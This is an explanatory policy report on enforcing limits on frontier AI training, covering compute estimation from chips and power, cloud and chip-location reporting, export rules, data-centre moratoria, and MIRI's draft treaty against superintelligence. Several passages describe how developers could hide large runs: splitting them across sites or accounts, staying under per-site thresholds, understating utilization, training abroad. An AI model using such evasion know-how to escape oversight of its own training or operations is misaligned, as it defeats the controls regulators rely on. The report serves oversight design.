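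Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Mowshowitz replies that bills like SB 27 would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worse off, because the serious restrictions fall on them. His reply is mostly right about startups that spend less than $1 billion a year on research. It is less convincing for a new company that has just passed that figure, because a cap on the research share would hurt it far more than it would hurt Google, which has a vast number of customers.

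Amodei sees less promise in research caps than Lifland does. He prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His approach rewards companies for making their models safer, while a cap slows careful and careless companies equally. But someone has to judge whether the safety improvements are good enough, and Lifland argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about this. A cap avoids that judgement but requires agreement on what counts as research, which is sometimes hard to decide. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for research.

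Opponents can also say that the evidence is too weak to justify such a strong law. METR's estimate covers one company, has a wide range, and relies heavily on data that Anthropic has withheld from the public. The legislature could address much of this objection by starting the monthly reports before the cap and moving independent verification from 2028 to 2027. If the reports then showed that AI was not speeding up research at the other companies, the state could set a loose cap and a short wait. This delay would leave companies without limits for a few more months, which supporters who expect full automation of AI research in 2027 think is too long.

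## How a limit on training could be measured and enforced

A company that breaks a limit on training is unlikely to report it, so officials need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. Frontier training uses so many chips and so much electricity that chip sellers, data center operators and electricity suppliers could provide some of that evidence.

### From chips to operations

If officials know which chips a company used and for how long, they can estimate the size of a training run without knowing anything about the model:

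training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 percent utilization for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

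Sales records give the number of chips, and manufacturers publish the chips' peak speed. The data centre's logs give the hours of use, 72 million chip-hours in this example. Officials can check the logs against the electricity meter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists the power draw of an H100, a common Nvidia chip, as 700 watts. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Utilization is the hardest number to check, because it comes from the developer's own software.

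| Change to the example | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| None | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| Utilization is 30 percent | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Utilization is 50 percent | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Chips use 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Chips serve customers for half the month | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Officials count four equal sites separately | 2.6 × 10^25 per site |

The run passes 10^26 operations if utilization reaches 38.6 percent, and no outside official could reliably tell 38 percent from 39. The number format matters even more. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, and under those assumptions the same chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days instead of 29.

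This method is therefore too rough for borderline cases, but it can expose a large lie. If the company reported only 10^25 operations, that would imply a utilization of about 4 percent, and officials would ask what else the chips had been doing. If the company said the chips were serving customers, officials could look at the traffic between them, since training needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model. They could also compare the total with the estimate from parameters and training tokens.

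The laws count all the operations used to train a model, so splitting a run across sites does not change its legal size. But splitting does make the run harder to detect. An inspector who visited only one of the four sites would find evidence of a run of 2.6 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold in the state laws.

### Who would know about a large run

| Source of information | US law or bill | Status | Main weakness |
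|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | SB 27 (monthly reports on computing) | Introduced | The company chooses how to count, and independent checks start late |
| Auditors | Illinois SB 315; FRONTIER Act, July version | Enacted, with audits from 2028; in committee | The company hires the auditor and may hide chips from it |
| Cloud companies' customer records | Commerce Department rule on remote access; Cloud Security Act | In force; introduced | Neither requires reports on American customers |
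| Chip location checks | Chip Security Act | In the House's final defence bill, not yet law | Location doesn't reveal what a chip is computing |
| Whistleblowers | SB 53; federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In force; introduced | SB 53's main protection covers only staff who work on safety risks |
| Intelligence agencies | Existing powers | In force | They may miss smaller sites, and the law limits spying on Americans |

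Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these for exposing a large secret run, because such a run is hard to carry out with only a few people. Scher and colleagues counted 470 contributors listed in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5. But SB 53 sets no limit on training, so an employee who reported an enormous run would not be reporting a violation.

Intelligence agencies are good at finding large data centres. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, because such sites have large footprints, electrical substations and a lot of waste heat. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips in a building are training a model or answering customers' questions.

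### Cloud customers and training abroad

The Commerce Department long held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. It adopted this position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country.

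A Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, closes part of this gap. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would take about a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26, so the rule covers much smaller projects than the state laws do. But if officials apply the threshold to each data centre separately, a customer could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 sites and stay below it.

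One stated purpose of the rule is to prevent these companies from using American chips to train advanced "SI models". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", but the administration uses it to mean advanced AI, so the rule applies to ordinary AI chips whether or not a model is superintelligent. It is probably the closest thing in force to a federal limit on training, but it targets foreign companies, not American ones.

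American developers can also train abroad. The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. However, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. A limit that covered only data centres in the United States would encourage companies to move their largest runs to countries such as Malaysia. Congress could prevent this by applying the limit to American companies wherever their chips are.

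An earlier rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Cloud companies were also supposed to ask customers whether they planned to export a model they had trained, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced this rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

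These rules don't require an American cloud company to report that an American customer has rented 100,000 chips. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors are concerned with China and other adversaries, and a company that doesn't want to lose a large customer could say nothing. SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify customers who could train a covered model, but it was vetoed.

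A better rule would require cloud companies to report every customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for a month. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 chips perform about 10^24 operations in that time. To complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month without triggering a report, a developer would have to spread it over about 100 accounts. The rule would still not cover developers that own their data centres, so those developers would have to register their chips.

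### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to stop them being smuggled to China. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House included the act and two other export-control bills in its final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was expected to pass the package within days. As of 9 December, the act was not yet law.

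The act as drafted allows inspections of facilities, statements from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signals, or "pings", are the strictest option. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server.

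The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account.

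Even perfect location checks would do little to enforce a limit on American companies. A check on a chip in Texas would confirm where it was without revealing that it was training an illegally large model. The checks are much more useful against training abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. On the assumptions in the example, even the lower figure is enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

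The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same package, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months. The ban would not affect less powerful chips such as the H200, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved in January from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Export controls can make a large Chinese run slower and more expensive, but they can't cap its size.

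### Limiting data centres

Congress could avoid counting operations by limiting the buildings where training happens. The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would do this by pausing new AI data centres until Congress passes protections. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that leading and incoming House Democrats also called for one in November. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports the idea and will probably chair the committee from January.

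Most of the pressure for a moratorium has little to do with superintelligence. Food & Water Watch's *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, an appeal for the Sanders bill, emphasises electricity prices, water use and pollution. A law that resolved those complaints might end political support for the moratorium, whatever was happening in AI research.

A moratorium on data centre construction is easy to enforce because a large data centre is very hard to build in secret. Inspectors do not need to know about utilization or number formats. But a company could still use existing chips for a run far above 10^26 operations.

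A company could also move chips from serving customers to research. If it already devotes 60 percent of its computing to research, moving the other 40 percent would increase its research computing by two thirds without adding any chips. Better algorithms would also keep improving its models.

Over several years, the moratorium would have a larger effect. With a fixed supply of chips, training runs could not keep growing at their recent pace for long, and companies would then have strong reasons to build abroad. A moratorium would also limit computing for hospitals, businesses and ordinary chatbot users, who don't train frontier models. It makes sense as a way to slow the whole AI industry but is a poor substitute for a limit on training.

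### The strictest published proposal

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter than any American bill. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a model met this definition, because the agreement would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. These limits are:

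| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

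The limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws and below the training compute of some well-known open-weight models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and because algorithms will probably improve before any agreement takes effect.

A limit this low requires inspectors to find small clusters. The table shows how long different clusters would need to reach it, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed. The last column gives their target for registering clusters after the agreement takes effect.

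| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them where inspectors could monitor them. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let the chips run finished models but make training impractical. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

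The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward. This is fairly practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods for general AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Some of this research would be banned outright, and people could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would verify compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers.

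These restrictions are the most controversial part of the proposal, but the compute limits would not stay effective without them. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To match that fall, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop below a single chip in about two and a half years. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the limit would have to drop that far in about 14 months.

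### Feasibility, privacy and foreign compliance

The danger from unmonitored chips depends on their number, not their share of the world's chips. Scher and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that finding all the existing chips would take a huge effort for little benefit, since new chips will soon outnumber them. But they also expect clusters of 16 chips to be challenging to find. They doubt that today's chips are secure enough for remote monitoring and cite an estimate of two to five years to develop better mechanisms, so the draft begins with inspectors on site.

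Scher and colleagues' monitoring is mainly designed to detect training. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has changed. If finished models can do AI research, inspectors also have to know what those models are working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive controls and might be impossible.

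The proposal would also give governments a lot of information about companies and researchers, which an authoritarian leader could misuse. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom far more. They point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts some nuclear research, and they suggest narrow powers and transparency to prevent abuse.

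Their reply is fairly convincing for large data centres, where inspectors would mostly monitor machines. It is less convincing for the research restrictions, because officials would question scientists and track their jobs. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is close would reasonably see this as a large and certain loss of privacy in exchange for protection from an uncertain danger.

Foreign compliance is the hardest problem. Countries could request inspections of suspicious sites, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to an inspection, and the council would begin with only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. To partly make up for this, both countries would receive all the agreement's monitoring data and continue to use their own spies and satellites.

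If a country cheated, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy its AI hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly would make cheating less likely. The threat might deter a small country, but either leading member seems unlikely to bomb the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with shared information and advance notice of large training runs.

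### What a US statute could do alone

Congress does not need China's agreement to enforce a limit of 10^26 operations on American companies. A developer with only 1,000 H100s would need about three years to reach that limit, so officials could concentrate on clusters of several thousand chips or more. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and Congress could require them to keep a register of who buys their chips. It could also require:

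- notice of a large run before it starts, with its planned size and location
- reports from cloud companies on large customers, including American ones
- access for federal inspectors to training logs, power records and chips
- protection and rewards for employees who report a secret run

The inspectors would have a precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would already be inside the companies. Comparing their findings with sales and electricity records would make a large secret training run very risky for a company, particularly if executives could go to prison for it.

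Restricting research would be much harder, because a ban on publishing or teaching better training methods would restrict speech directly, unlike a limit on operations. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before a higher court ruled on whether it had that power. A ban on AI research papers would probably face a stronger challenge, because the danger is more disputed and thousands of people already know the basic methods.

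American law would also have little control over a Chinese company that used Chinese chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Export controls might delay that somewhat, but a statute could not prevent it.

Enforcement at home would also get harder each year. If algorithms keep improving tenfold a year, in two years a developer could do with 100 chips what takes 10,000 today, and officials would find it very hard to locate so few chips.
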